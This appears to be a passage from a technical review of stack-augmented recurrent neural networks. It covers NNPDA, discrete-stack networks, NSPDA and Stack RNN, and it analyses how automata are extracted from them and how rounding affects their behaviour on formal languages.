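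$$P_J = \prod_{m=1}^{4} \big(b_m S_m + (1-b_m)(1-S_m)\big), \qquad A^{t+1} = \sum_{J,k,l} W^a_{Jkl}\, P_J^t R_k^t I_l^t.$$

With only two state neurons, at 0.9 and 0.2, the products for the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 would be 0.08, 0.02, 0.72 and 0.18. The products always add up to 1, and Sun and colleagues interpret them as the probabilities of being in each binary state. Since every code has its own weight, the controller can push in any set of binary states and pop in the others.

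This requires more weights. There are four reading neurons, including one for the empty stack, and three input neurons, so the action needs 16 × 4 × 3 = 192 weights instead of 48. Each further state neuron would double that number. The next state still comes from the third-order formula.

This change also simplifies the extraction. Once the states are rounded, one product equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the action equals a single weight. Sun and colleagues therefore round the action weights to −1, 0 or 1, with thresholds at ±0.5. Each rounded weight is one rule of the automaton.

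### The trap state and other hints

For the training signal, Sun and colleagues used the "dead state" hint that Das, Giles and Sun had developed. In the string abcaa, the first a after the marker c does not match the b before the marker, so no continuation can make the string legal. Training stops at that symbol, and the network learns to enter a trap state, where the last state neuron is 0. This neuron should be 1 at the end of all other strings, including incomplete ones such as ab.

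Legal and incomplete strings then have the same target for the state neuron, so only the stack can distinguish them. Sun and colleagues required an empty stack for legal strings and weakly encouraged a stack length of at least 1 for incomplete ones. They ignored the stack for strings in the trap state.

This hint requires a lot of prior knowledge. Das and colleagues assume a teacher who knows enough of the grammar to mark, in every illegal string, the first symbol that rules out any legal continuation. Labels on a finite set of complete strings can't supply this information, because they can't establish that a beginning has no legal continuation. The teacher must therefore already know some of the rules that grammatical inference is supposed to find.

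In 1992 Das and colleagues measured how much the hint helped on four simpler languages. The table gives the percentage of test strings of up to 15 symbols that the trained networks misclassified, first with the hint and then without it.

| Controller | Parentheses | $a^nb^n$ | $a^nb^ncb^ma^m$ | $a^{n+m}b^nc^m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0 / failed | 8.9 / failed | failed / failed | failed / failed |
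| Second-order | 0 / 3.07 | 0 / 2.67 | 5.56 / failed | 0 / failed |
| Third-order | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.03 | 3.98 / failed | 0 / failed |

"Failed" means that training did not converge. The first-order controller thus learned parentheses only with the hint, and no controller learned either of the last two languages without it. Nearly all the strings are illegal, as in the $1^n0^n$ test, and a network that rejected every string would have scored better on $a^nb^ncb^ma^m$ than the third-order network did.

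Das and colleagues tried three other kinds of help in 1993. One was incremental learning, in which training starts with short strings and adds longer ones later. This method requires no knowledge of the automaton. It reduced the average number of string presentations from 5,644 to 2,671 for parentheses, from 15,912 to 8,326 for postfix expressions (in which the operator follows its operands), and from more than 200,000 to 108,200 for $a^nb^n$.

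In a third-order network, one can write a known move of the automaton into the weights before training. Das and colleagues preset one, two or three weights this way for the postfix language and reported faster learning. They also used structured examples, such as ((ab)c), whose brackets show the order in which the grammar generates the letters. The network can interpret the brackets as pushes and pops. With these examples it learned the palindrome language for two symbols, but the examples already contained much of the stack strategy that an extraction is supposed to discover.

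Later results make the need for hints less clear. In *The Neural State Pushdown Automata*, Mali, Ororbia and Giles (2019) retrained the NNPDA with newer methods on a palindrome language. Second- and third-order versions reached perfect training accuracy in 81 to 100 epochs, with or without the dead state. But their test error was 7 percent on strings of up to 60 symbols, while a network with a discrete stack made no errors. Butoi and colleagues tested a related hint, training the network to predict at each step which symbols may legally come next. This hint helped in some cases but had no consistent effect across languages and architectures.

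### Four errors, then none

Sun and colleagues trained the full-order network in two stages of 200 epochs. The first used all 39 strings of up to three symbols and the four legal strings of length five. The second used all 363 strings of up to five symbols and the eight legal strings of length seven. They presented a legal string after every five illegal ones and used five times the learning rate for it.

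They then tested all 29,523 strings of up to nine symbols, accepting a string if the last state neuron ended above 0.5 and the stack length at 0.5 or below. There were four errors:

| String | Legal? | State neuron | Stack length | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ababcbaba | yes | 0.9898 | 1.0776 | reject |
| abbacabba | yes | 0.9973 | 0.7301 | reject |
| bbbacabbb | yes | 0.9994 | 0.5302 | reject |
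| abcbbbcbb | no | 0.9744 | 0.4543 | accept |

The error rate of about 0.01 percent is misleadingly low, because only 31 of the test strings are legal and the training sets already contained the 15 shortest. The network rejected three of the remaining 16, which all have length nine.

After rounding, the network correctly classified all 21,523,359 strings of up to 15 symbols. These include 255 legal strings, 128 of them of length 15, so this is much better evidence than the large test for $1^n0^n$. But Sun and colleagues also turned on a monitor that had been off in the first test. It checked the last state neuron, and as soon as that neuron became 0, it stopped processing the string and classified it as illegal.

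The improvement therefore can't all be credited to rounding. The fifth symbol of abcbbbcbb makes the string illegal, because it is a b where an a is needed. If the unrounded network entered the trap state at that point, the monitor alone would have corrected this error. The monitor couldn't have corrected the other three errors, in which legal strings were rejected because of what was left on the stack.

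### How ababcbaba fails

The trace of ababcbaba shows where such a leftover comes from. The last column gives the difference between the soft stack's length and the height of a discrete stack.

| Input | Action | Soft stack afterwards, bottom to top | Excess length |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0000 | 1 a | 0 |
| b | 0.9716 | 1 a, 0.9716 b | −0.0284 |
| a | 0.9936 | 1 a, 0.9716 b, 0.9936 a | −0.0348 |
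| b | 0.9932 | 1 a, 0.9716 b, 0.9936 a, 0.9932 b | −0.0416 |
| c | 0.0810 | the same, with 0.0810 c on top | 0.0394 |
| b | −0.9981 | 1 a, 0.9716 b, 0.9936 a, 0.0761 b | 0.0413 |
| a | −0.8207 | 1 a, 0.9716 b, 0.2491 a | 0.2207 |
| b | −0.8674 | 1 a, 0.3533 b | 0.3533 |
| a | −0.2757 | 1 a, 0.0776 b | 1.0776 |

The four pushes are almost perfect. At the marker, the network should leave the stack unchanged, but it pushes 0.081 of c. The next pop removes this c first, so it leaves 0.0761 of the b that it should have removed completely.

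From here on, the errors compound. The next reading contains 0.0761 of b as well as a, and the controller pops only 0.8207, which leaves more of the wrong letter for the following step. By the last symbol, the reading is 0.6467 of a and 0.3533 of b. The action is a weighted average of the responses to the two letters, and the response to the mismatched b is a push, so the controller pops only 0.2757. The first a of the string therefore stays on the stack, and the network rejects.

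The excess here grows from 0.04 to 1.08 in three symbols, unlike the error of an LSTM counter that is off by about the same amount at every step. Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020) later proved that a different soft stack can stay close to a discrete one after arbitrarily many operations, but the NNPDA's stack has no such guarantee.

We can also test step agreement directly by rounding the actions in the trace at 0.5. The first eight become four pushes, a no-operation and three pops, which match the actions of a correct automaton. The ninth, at the last symbol, becomes a no-operation where the automaton pops. By then, the soft stack has already been drifting from the automaton's stack for several steps, even though the rounded actions agreed.

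### The seven-state machine

The tree search found twelve binary states, which Sun and colleagues merged into seven. Their description and the published traces show when the machine is in each of them.

| State | Binary codes | When the machine is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | at the start |
| 2 | 1011, 0011 | after reading b before the marker, or just after the marker if the last letter was a |
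| 3 | 0101 | after reading a before the marker, or just after the marker if the last letter was b |
| 4 | 1101 | after reading a before the marker |
| 5 | 1111 | after reading b before the marker |
| 6 | 0111 | after at least one match |
| 7 | 0110, 0010, 0100, 1100, 0000 | in the trap state |

Before the marker, the machine pushes every letter while moving among states 2 to 5. After the marker, it pops matching letters in state 6 and enters state 7 at the first mismatch. Its stack is the same as the two-state machine's on every legal string.

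Its states are organized differently. State 3 occurs both before and after the marker, so the state and the top of the stack are both needed to determine whether the machine has read c. In state 3, if a is on top, the machine has just pushed that a and is still before the marker. If b is on top, it has just read c. State 2 works the same way with a and b exchanged.

Translating this machine into the two-state one therefore requires the top of the stack as well as the controller's state. The two machines also predict different results when someone changes the stack. Changing the top letter from b to a after abc makes the two-state machine accept the continuation aa, as in the earlier comparison of palindrome machines. The same change leaves the seven-state machine in state 3 with a on top, as if the marker had not come yet, so it pushes both a's and rejects. It would accept the continuation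 caa.

Sun and colleagues did not try this, but their trace suggests that the trained network would respond the same way. In ababcbaba, the state vectors after the first a and after c differ by less than 0.05 in every neuron. Given the same reading and input, the network should choose nearly the same action.

The codes also make it less clear why the full-order formula was necessary. With a on top of the stack and a as input, the machine pushes in states 3 and 4, where the third neuron is 0, and pops in states 2 and 6, where it is 1. With b on top and b as input, the first neuron minus the second is 0 or 1 in the states that push and −1 in those that pop. In both cases the pushing states are linearly separable from the popping states, so a third-order formula could have produced these actions from these states. The full-order formula may have mattered mainly during training, when the codes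 were still changing. That would fit with Mali and colleagues later training third-order networks successfully.

### Leaving the trap state

Sun and colleagues ended every path of the tree search when it reached a trap state. They then drew a closed loop on state 7 because they knew that an illegal beginning can never become legal. In the 1998 version of their diagram, they labeled this loop as a push on any symbol. The loop describes what the monitor enforces, and they did not extract it from the network.

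Checking the transitions out of the trap states showed that the rounded network can leave them. The string bbcbabacabab becomes illegal at its fifth symbol, but the network finishes it in state 1111, one of the states for reading letters before the marker. Likewise, aaacabbcb becomes illegal at its sixth symbol, but the network finishes it in 1011. The test of 21,523,359 strings could not detect this because the monitor stopped every string at its first trap state, so the test result applies only to the rounded network together with the monitor.

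A network that leaves the trap state fails step agreement, because the automaton stays there. It can still reject an illegal string, because acceptance also requires an empty stack. For example, when the unrounded network reads acabc, its last state neuron is at 0.0003 after acab, which indicates the trap state. The final c raises the neuron to 0.9684, well outside the trap. But the network pushed 0.7667 of b and 0.9684 of c in the last two steps, bringing the stack length to 1.8805, so it correctly rejects the string.

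The stack does not always provide this protection. The unrounded network accepted abcbbbcbb, so it ended in a non-trap state with a nearly empty stack, four symbols after the fatal mismatch. It had either left the trap state or never entered it.

It is not known whether the rounded network ever accepts an illegal string without the monitor. If it left the trap in state 5 with only letters on its stack and b on top, the ordinary rules would treat those letters as the first half of a new palindrome. Reading c and then the stored letters in reverse would empty the stack, and the network would accept an illegal string. If the stack also contained a c that the network pushed while in the trap, the outcome would depend on rules that no legal string uses. Continuing the search past the trap states would have taken little work, because there are only 192 combinations of state code, reading and input.

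## Discrete stacks and explicit rewrite rules during training

Sun and colleagues rounded the palindrome network after training, which removed the small errors that had made it reject ababcbaba. A network can also round its values at every step, both during and after training. Small errors then can't grow, and the extracted automaton is little more than a list of the network's moves. But rounding removes the gradient, so training has to rely on something else.

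### Clusters that run together

In *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) studied second-order networks without a stack. During training, the hidden states formed clusters that corresponded to the states of an automaton. In 14 of 15 trained networks, these clusters became unstable on longer strings. One network learned to recognize binary strings without 000 from 100 examples of up to 15 symbols. When it read strings of up to 50 symbols, its clusters gradually merged until they were indistinguishable.

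Rounding a network's hidden values after ordinary training can stop it working correctly. When Zeng and colleagues did this with fixed cut-offs, the network could no longer classify even its training strings correctly, because its clusters had formed in places that didn't suit the cut-offs. Sun and colleagues had avoided this by adjusting their rounding to each trained network. *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* identifies the underlying weakness, which is that training takes no account of the later rounding.

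### A threshold inside the loop

In *Discrete Recurrent Neural Networks for Grammatical Inference* (1994), the same three researchers therefore put the rounding inside the network and gave it a discrete stack. Each hidden unit computes

$$h_i^t = g(a_i^t), \qquad a_i^t = \sum_j \big(w^x_{ij} + v^r_{ij}\big)\, S_j^{t-1}, \qquad S_i^t = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if } h_i^t \ge 0.5 \\ 0.2 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

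where $g$ is the sigmoid from the NNPDA. Every input symbol $x$ has its own set of weights $w^x$, and every symbol $r$ on top of the stack has its own set $v^r$. If the stack is empty, the $v$ term drops out. Only the rounded values $S$ reach the next step. Zeng and colleagues chose 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1 because a unit at 0 would have no influence on the next step.

One hidden unit, the indicator, should be above 0.5 at the end of a legal string. Another, the action unit, controls the stack and isn't copied back to the next step. The network pushes the current input symbol if the action unit is above 0.6, pops if it is below 0.4, and otherwise leaves the stack unchanged. The stack holds whole symbols but has the same three restrictions as the NNPDA's stack.

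Extraction is now simple, with no clusters to find or cut-offs to choose. A network with three hidden units feeds two of them back, so it has at most four states. For each state that occurs, one sets $S$ to its values, tries every combination of input and top symbol, and records the next state and the action.

The automaton has step agreement with the network by construction. It also has causal agreement, as long as the table covers the altered situation. If someone overwrites the top symbol, the network applies the row for the new symbol, because nothing else enters the formula. A controller of this kind could keep a copy of a short word in its hidden state, but the copy would appear in the table as extra states.

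The same argument explains the stability. Each step starts from one of a few isolated points and returns exactly to one of them. Even a string of a million symbols therefore uses only moves from the finite table, and a leftover of 0.02 per pair of brackets can't occur. A stable network can still have learned a wrong move, which it will then make every time.

### Borrowing the sigmoid's slope

The rounding makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere, so Zeng and colleagues replace it with a pseudo-gradient. They run the network with the rounded values, but wherever the chain rule calls for the derivative of $S$, they insert the derivative of $h$. For a weight $w$, this gives

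$$\frac{\partial h_i^t}{\partial w} = g'(a_i^t)\Big(e_i^t + \sum_k \big(w^x_{ik}+v^r_{ik}\big)\frac{\partial h_k^{t-1}}{\partial w}\Big).$$

The term $e_i^t$ is the direct effect of the weight at this step. It equals $S_j^{t-1}$ if $w$ is a weight currently in use from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example of an all-or-nothing push, the controller computed 0.30 when the value should have been above 0.5. At an output of 0.30, the sigmoid's slope is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the pseudo-gradient gives a direction. At an output of 0.02, the slope is only about 0.02. Zeng and colleagues interpret the slope as a hint about which direction the step is in and how close it is.

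The pseudo-gradient is only a rough guide to how the rounded network will respond to an update. Raising a unit's value from 0.30 to 0.31 changes nothing in the rounded network, although the pseudo-gradient predicts a small effect on all later steps. When the unit crosses 0.5, its rounded value jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and many later moves may change at once. An update meant to reduce the error can therefore increase it.

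The error also depends on the stack's depth $d$, which rises by 1 with a push and falls by 1 with a pop. Zeng and colleagues again replace the derivative of this jump with the action unit's pseudo-gradient, and sum it over the string. The gradient has no term for how a different push would have changed the symbol the network reads later.

With $h_0$ for the indicator and $h_A$ for the action unit, the errors are:

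| | Legal string | Illegal string |
|---|---|---|
| End of the string reached | $\frac12\big((1-h_0)^2 + d^2\big)$ | $h_0 - d$ if positive, otherwise 0 |
| Attempt to pop an empty stack | $\frac12(1-h_A)^2 - d$ | 0 |

As in the NNPDA, a legal string should end with the indicator on and the stack empty. If the network reads an illegal string to its end, the error is positive only if the stack is empty, because $d$ is a whole number and $h_0$ is below 1. An attempt to pop an empty stack counts as a rejection, so it needs correcting only in legal strings. In that case $d$ is 0, so the term $-d$ adds nothing to the error, but its pseudo-gradient still trains the network to push more beforehand.

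### Five languages and a one-state machine

Zeng and colleagues used the same five languages as Das, Giles and Sun. Their training sets contained all strings up to a certain length, and they repeated the legal strings until there were about half as many legal examples as illegal ones. The table gives the results with the dead-state hint. A run counts as successful if the network generalized perfectly to strings of any length.

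| Language | Training strings | Maximum length | Hidden units | Successful runs | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | 46 | 6 | 3 | 10 of 10 | 29 |
| Postfix expressions | 63 | 7 | 4 | 9 of 10 | 62 |
| $a^nb^n$ | 32 | 6 | 4 | 8 of 10 | 127 |
| $a^{m+n}b^mc^n$ | 120 | 8 | 5 | 8 of 10 | 63 |
| $a^nb^ncb^ma^m$ | 150 | 7 | 7 | 1 of 1 | 698 |

The five failures in the table were runs that had not converged after 1,000 epochs. Without the hint, failures were more common, and some networks overfitted, using too many states to fit the training strings and then failing on new ones. Zeng and colleagues left open how to prevent this in general. They list results without the hint only for the first three languages, and the training sets had to be much larger. For $a^nb^n$ the set grew from 32 strings to 760. Only four legal strings have up to eight letters, so about 250 of the 760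 must have been copies.

Starting with short strings didn't help the discrete networks, although it had roughly halved the training that Das and colleagues needed for the NNPDA. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a soft network trained on short strings has no definite rule for long ones and can adjust later, whereas a discrete network learns a rule for strings of every length, which is then hard to change. Discrete networks also needed about 30 percent more epochs on average. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because they had to classify every training string correctly, while the soft networks could stop once each error was below 0.2.

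A counter is enough to recognize each of the five languages. The marked palindrome language would have been a harder test for this controller, because the input and the top symbol contribute to $a_i^t$ only as a sum, as they do in Sun and colleagues' second-order controller.

The machine extracted for parentheses, which the network learned without hints, has a single state:

| Top of the stack | On reading ( | On reading ) |
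|---|---|---|
| empty | push | push |
| ( | push | pop |
| ) | push | push |

The machine pushes any unmatched closing bracket onto the stack, and no rule ever removes it. On the string `())(`, the machine pushes the first opening bracket, pops it when it reads the matching closing bracket, and then pushes the remaining two symbols. It rejects the string because the stack can't become empty again. The automaton that Sun and colleagues extracted for the same language tries to pop an empty stack instead. Although both automata recognize the same language, their runs differ, and here we know which run is the network's.

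The machine for $a^nb^n$, extracted from a network trained with hints, is more conventional. It pushes every a and pops one for each b. It attempts to pop even if a b arrives when the stack is empty, and it has a dead state for strings that can no longer become legal.

### Rules that replace two symbols with one

*A Connectionist Symbol Manipulator That Discovers the Structure of Context-Free Languages* (Mozer and Das, 1992) presents a network that learns the rules of a grammar instead of a table of moves. A context-free grammar is a list of rewrite rules, such as "replace S with aX". A parser can apply these rules backwards, for example by replacing aX with S. If it can reduce the whole string to the start symbol S, the string is legal.

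The network does this with "demon" units, each of which responds to one particular pair of symbols at the top of the stack. When the pair appears, the demon pops both symbols and pushes a single symbol that stands for them. When no demon responds, the network pushes the next input symbol. Six rules of this kind are enough for the marked palindromes, apart from the string c by itself:

$$ca \to X, \quad Sa \to X, \quad aX \to S, \quad cb \to Y, \quad Sb \to Y, \quad bY \to S.$$

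On abcba, a network with these rules would go through the following steps.

| Symbol pushed | Stack after the push | Replacements | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | | a |
| b | a b | | a b |
| c | a b c | | a b c |
| b | a b c b | cb → Y, bY → S | a S |
| a | a S a | Sa → X, aX → S | S: accept |

If the fourth symbol were an a, the stack would become a b X. No rule applies to bX, so the b would stay on the stack and the network would reject.

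Such a grammar translates directly into a PDA. Reading a symbol becomes a push, and each demon becomes an $\varepsilon$-move that pops two symbols and pushes one. Unlike the NNPDA, the network can make several stack moves per input symbol and can store symbols that don't occur in the input. The rules define these new symbols, so extraction avoids the usual difficulty of working out what they mean.

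Mozer and Das trained the network on four simple grammars with fairly small sets of legal and illegal strings. It has only one layer of adjustable weights, which they say makes its behaviour easy to interpret. A demon's weights show which pair it responds to and which symbol it pushes, and together these form a rule. These rules are less exact than Zeng and colleagues' table because, to make gradient descent possible, demons can be partly active and symbols on the stack can have a thickness, much like the lengths in the NNPDA. A demon that is 0.9 active would presumably leave some of the old pair behind, so the rules describe the network's run exactly only if training drives the demons fully on or off.

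The companion paper by Das and Mozer (1993), *A connectionist symbol manipulator that induces rewrite rules in context-free grammars*, restricts the method to LR(0) grammars, which a parser can apply from left to right without looking at the next symbol. Das and Mozer add that the design could be extended to LR(n) grammars, which allow $n$ symbols of lookahead, and wrongly claim that every context-free grammar is of this kind. A deterministic PDA can recognize any language with an LR(n) grammar, whatever $n$ is, but it cannot recognize palindromes without a marker, so the extension would not cover them.

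### The neural state pushdown automaton

In 2019 Mali and colleagues introduced the neural state pushdown automaton (NSPDA), which combines the higher-order controller of the NNPDA with a discrete, or "digital", stack. The NSPDA rounds its state neurons to 0 or 1 at every step and has a separate action neuron for each symbol. Each action neuron computes a value between −1 and 1, then pushes its symbol if the value is above 0.13, pops if it is below −0.09, and otherwise does nothing.

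The network draws its stack readings at random from narrow intervals so that backpropagation has a continuous value to use. After a push, the reading neuron for that symbol has a value between 0.901 and 0.992. The value is between 0.025 and 0.110 after a pop, and below 0.01 after a no-operation. Because the readings vary, the same situation could lead to different moves if a weighted sum is close to a threshold, so an extracted table would be only nearly exact.

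A more serious problem with the published formula is that the reading depends on the last action, not on what the stack contains. Suppose the network pushes a, pushes b and pops b. The formula gives a reading that reflects the removal of b, although a is now on top. Taken literally, the formula would give the controller no information from deeper in the stack, and apart from the random noise, the network would be a finite automaton. But Mali and colleagues also write that the reading neurons track the symbol on top, so their program presumably does more than the formula. Anyone who wanted to extract a PDA would have to resolve this discrepancy first.

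They write known rules into the weights before training, as Das and colleagues had done with the NNPDA, but they don't publish an extracted automaton. Each known state gets its own neuron, which avoids an infeasible search. With four neurons in each group, a third-order network has $4^4 = 256$ weights for its states, and even if these were binary, there would be $2^{256}$ ways to set them. Training can still change the inserted weights.

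The networks that Mali and colleagues programmed completely, without training, made no errors on four languages, including palindromes, at lengths of up to 960. This result is hard to reconcile with their remark that the rules inserted into the second-order version contain no knowledge of what to push or pop. For the third-order version, it confirms that suitable weights exist, as Sun and colleagues had argued for the NNPDA.

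Inserting some of the rules before training sped up convergence, but by less than the "order of magnitude" claimed in the paper's abstract. The largest improvement was for the third-order network on $a^{n+m}b^nc^m$, from 293 epochs to 148. On palindromes, the same network went from 79 epochs to 72. A new two-stage training schedule that presents short strings first did give a tenfold gain, reducing the number of characters on $a^nb^n$ from 108,200 to 9,899. But the 108,200 figure is identical to the one Das and colleagues reported for the NNPDA in 1993, so it may not be a new measurement.

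The noise regularization had a clearer effect. During training, Mali and colleagues pick a random part of the weight matrices, multiply it by random factors and compute the gradient from the altered weights. They recommend a noise level between 8 and 30 percent. Trained on strings of up to 21 symbols and tested on strings of up to 60, the third-order network had the following error rates:

| Language | Without noise | With noise |
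|---|---|---|
| Palindromes | 2.99% | 0.00% |
| $a^nb^n$ | 1.55% | 0.01% |
| $a^nb^ncb^ma^m$ | 4.19% | 0.00% |
| $a^{n+m}b^nc^m$ | 2.00% | 0.00% |

A discrete network can therefore overfit even when its stack works perfectly, and in these experiments random disturbances helped it find better rules.

The hardest test was a parenthesis language that appears to be Dyck-2. With inserted rules, the third-order NSPDA misclassified 0.88 percent of the test strings and the second-order version 2.58 percent. The regularized NNPDA misclassified 27.09 percent. Mali and colleagues conclude that prior rules are critical for Dyck-2, but they give no result for an NSPDA without them, so the advantage over the NNPDA could come from the rules, the discrete stack or both. A different network with several soft stacks, whose actions the experimenters rounded, misclassified 3.97 percent, so a low error rate on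 this language doesn't require inserted rules.

The error rates are probably more useful for ranking the networks than for judging how close each one is to a PDA. An LSTM was wrong on 97.88 percent of the strings, whereas random guessing should be wrong about half the time. Either a correct answer requires more than the right verdict at the end of the string, or the test is unusual in some other way.

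### Back to soft stacks

The same group soon moved away from this design. In *Recognizing Long Grammatical Sequences Using Recurrent Networks*, Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2020) say that the NSPDA's higher-order weights make it computationally demanding to train on real-world data. They built five simpler networks with soft stacks and only eight hidden units. The Dyck-2 training strings had up to 55 symbols. The table shows the percentage of test strings that two of the networks classified correctly. The multiplicative controller approximates a second-order one by multiplying the contributions of the input and the previous state.

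| Controller | Up to 102 symbols, average of ten runs | 120 symbols, best network | 160 symbols, best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 99.99 | 86.5 | 53 |
| Multiplicative | 100 | 92 | 90 |

These networks trained reliably on Dyck-2, but they fell below 100 percent on the longer strings, so they are not perfect PDAs. Tests on moderately long strings could easily miss this. Mali and colleagues likewise recommend using long strings to test whether a network is acting as a PDA, particularly when the goal is to extract a minimal one.

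For extraction, Zeng and colleagues' network is still the better starting point when its training succeeds, because its table specifies the run completely. A soft stack makes success more likely on harder languages but makes it less certain what the network is doing. Mali and colleagues consider discrete stacks more stable and interpretable in theory, and suggest that future work combine discrete and continuous optimization.

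## Stack-augmented recurrent networks and the rounding of their actions

Zeng and colleagues rounded their network at every step of training, so they had no true gradient. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, instead trained a fully soft network and rounded its actions late in training or after it. Their Stack RNN predicts the next symbol in a stream of strings. Its soft stack is simpler than the NNPDA's stack of lengths and is still in use. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, call it the "superposition stack".

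### Three shifted copies of the stack

At each step, the hidden state $h_t$ determines three action weights and a value to push:

$$a_t = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_t), \qquad v_t = g(D h_t).$$

The softmax function turns any three numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and $g$ is the sigmoid. The network then makes three copies of its stack. One has $v_t$ on top and everything else moved down, one has its top removed and everything else moved up, and one is unchanged. The new stack is the weighted average of the three, cell by cell. With $s_t[0]$ for the top cell and $i > 0$ for the cells below,

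$$s_t[0] = a_t[\text{push}]\, v_t + a_t[\text{pop}]\, s_{t-1}[1] + a_t[\text{no-op}]\, s_{t-1}[0],$$

$$s_t[i] = a_t[\text{push}]\, s_{t-1}[i-1] + a_t[\text{pop}]\, s_{t-1}[i+1] + a_t[\text{no-op}]\, s_{t-1}[i].$$

Joulin and Mikolov write the no-operation term only for the top cell. Taken literally, this would make a pure no-operation erase everything below the top. *Stack Attention* (2023) gives the complete version. Both it and *StackTrans* (2025) put the same stack inside transformers.

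The controller reads the top $k$ cells, usually two, and computes

$$h_t = g\big(U x_t + R h_{t-1} + P s_{t-1}^{k}\big).$$

Empty stack cells contain −1. For the counting tasks, Joulin and Mikolov left out the no-operation and set $R$ to zero, so the controller had no memory of its own and everything it did depended only on the current symbol and the tops of the stacks. An extracted machine would need only one state, with no hidden states to cluster. But the network then has to store on a stack whatever an ordinary PDA would keep in its state.

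The NNPDA could push only the symbol it had just read, whereas the Stack RNN computes the value it pushes. This makes the Stack RNN more flexible, but the values on its stack have no labels.

### An average over action sequences

Suppose we run the network on a string, record the weights $a_t$ and the values $v_t$, and treat them as fixed. The final stack is then an average over all possible sequences of actions:

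$$s_T = \sum_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} a_t[x_t]\Big)\; S(x_1,\dots,x_T).$$

Each $x_t$ is a push, a pop or a no-operation, and $S(x_1,\dots,x_T)$ is the ordinary stack that results from these actions, where a push at step $t$ adds the value $v_t$.

The proof is by induction on $t$. Assume the stack before step $t$ is an average of ordinary stacks. Shifting an average up or down gives the average of the shifted stacks. Because the weights add up to 1, placing $v_t$ on top of the average is the same as placing it on top of every stack in it. Each update therefore replaces every stack in the average with three, one for each action, and each new stack's weight is the old weight times the weight of its action. After $T$ steps there are $3^T$ action sequences, though the network stores only the average of the resulting stacks.

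For example, suppose the network pushes a and then b onto an empty stack, each time with weight 0.5 on the push and 0.5 on the no-operation. The top cell is then half b, a quarter a and a quarter empty, whereas the NNPDA's stack of lengths gives the wrong proportions.

The average is still hard to interpret when each cell holds a single number. If a is 0.2, b is 0.8 and empty is −1, the top cell in this example contains

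$$0.5 \cdot 0.8 + 0.25 \cdot 0.2 + 0.25 \cdot (-1) = 0.2.$$

The controller would read this mixture as a whole a, which is on top in only a quarter of the total weight.

The formula also doesn't make the network a nondeterministic PDA. When such a machine forks, each copy's next move depends on its own stack. Here the controller reads only the average and applies the same action weights to every sequence.

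### What rounding keeps

Rounding the recorded weights keeps only the sequence that takes the highest-weighted action at every step. If that action has weight 0.95 at each of 40 steps, the sequence has $0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$ of the total weight, and the other 87 percent is spread over sequences that differ from it in at least one step.

Rounding can still roughly preserve the stack reading, because different sequences of actions can lead to the same reading. Right after a push with weight 0.95, the new value makes up at least 95 percent of the top cell, however long the string is. Errors from earlier steps appear when the network pops. Consider 20 pushes followed by 20 pops, each with weight 0.95 and with the remaining 0.05 on the no-operation. The stack ends up empty if no-operations replace at least as many pushes as pops, and such sequences carry about 0.66 of the total weight. Rounding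 raises this weight to 1. Whether the network's prediction changes depends on how the controller responds to the two readings.

In a running network, the rounded stack also feeds back into the controller, which may then compute different action weights. The rounded network can therefore take a sequence of actions that was not the heaviest in the soft network.

Joulin and Mikolov describe two ways of rounding the actions. In one version of the paper, they make the actions discrete at test time, which they say partially solves the problem of small errors on long sequences. In the conference version, they add a gentler procedure, multiplying the controller's weights by a factor that slowly grows towards infinity while training continues. They then search for stacks they can remove.

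If two actions have weights 0.95 and 0.05, doubling the softmax inputs raises the larger weight to 0.997. Over 40 steps, doubling raises the best sequence's share from 0.13 to 0.90, and tripling raises it to 0.994. But the extra training changes the network, so an automaton extracted afterward describes the retrained network and may not describe the original soft one.

### Counting with ten stacks

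For the counting tasks, Joulin and Mikolov used 40 hidden units and ten stacks. They trained the networks on strings with $n$ below 20 (or $n+m$ below 20) and tested them up to $n = 60$. The table gives the percentage of test lengths at which a network correctly predicted every predictable symbol. In $a^n b^m c^{n+m}$, the predictable symbols are every c except the first, and the a that begins the next string. A score above 33.3 percent means the network could handle longer strings than it had trained on.

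| Language | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Stack RNN | Stack RNN, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^nb^{2n}$ | 23.3 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 23.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^nb^nc^nd^n$ | 13.3 | 68.3 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$ | 33.3 | 100 | 43.3 | 100 |

Rounding changes the score only for $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$, raising it from 43.3 to 100 percent. The soft network must already have been close to a correct discrete machine, with small errors that kept it from working on long strings. How close it was is harder to judge, because the two versions of the paper describe different rounding procedures but print the same table. If the 100 percent came from the gentler procedure, its continued training may explain part of the improvement.

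The results on the other four languages show that a soft network can count correctly up to $n = 60$ without rounding. Its actions may still not have been nearly discrete, since a mixture of actions can also give the right predictions.

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) plotted the action weights of Stack RNNs that had one stack with eight numbers per cell. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 500. To reverse strings, one network pushed until the input ended and then popped. The best of ten runs on this task scored 100 percent. For arithmetic with brackets, another network pushed its intermediate result at each opening bracket, left the stack unchanged inside the brackets, and popped at each closing bracket. The best score on this task was 96.1 percent. Rounding the action weights should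 change little in either network.

Another network had to sort strings over five symbols, which requires several counters, and the best run scored 78.1 percent. The network put weight on push and no-operation at the same time. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, the new top cell is $0.6\,v_t + 0.4\,s_{t-1}[0]$, which combines the new value with the old one. Rounding would leave only $v_t$ on top and break this method of counting.

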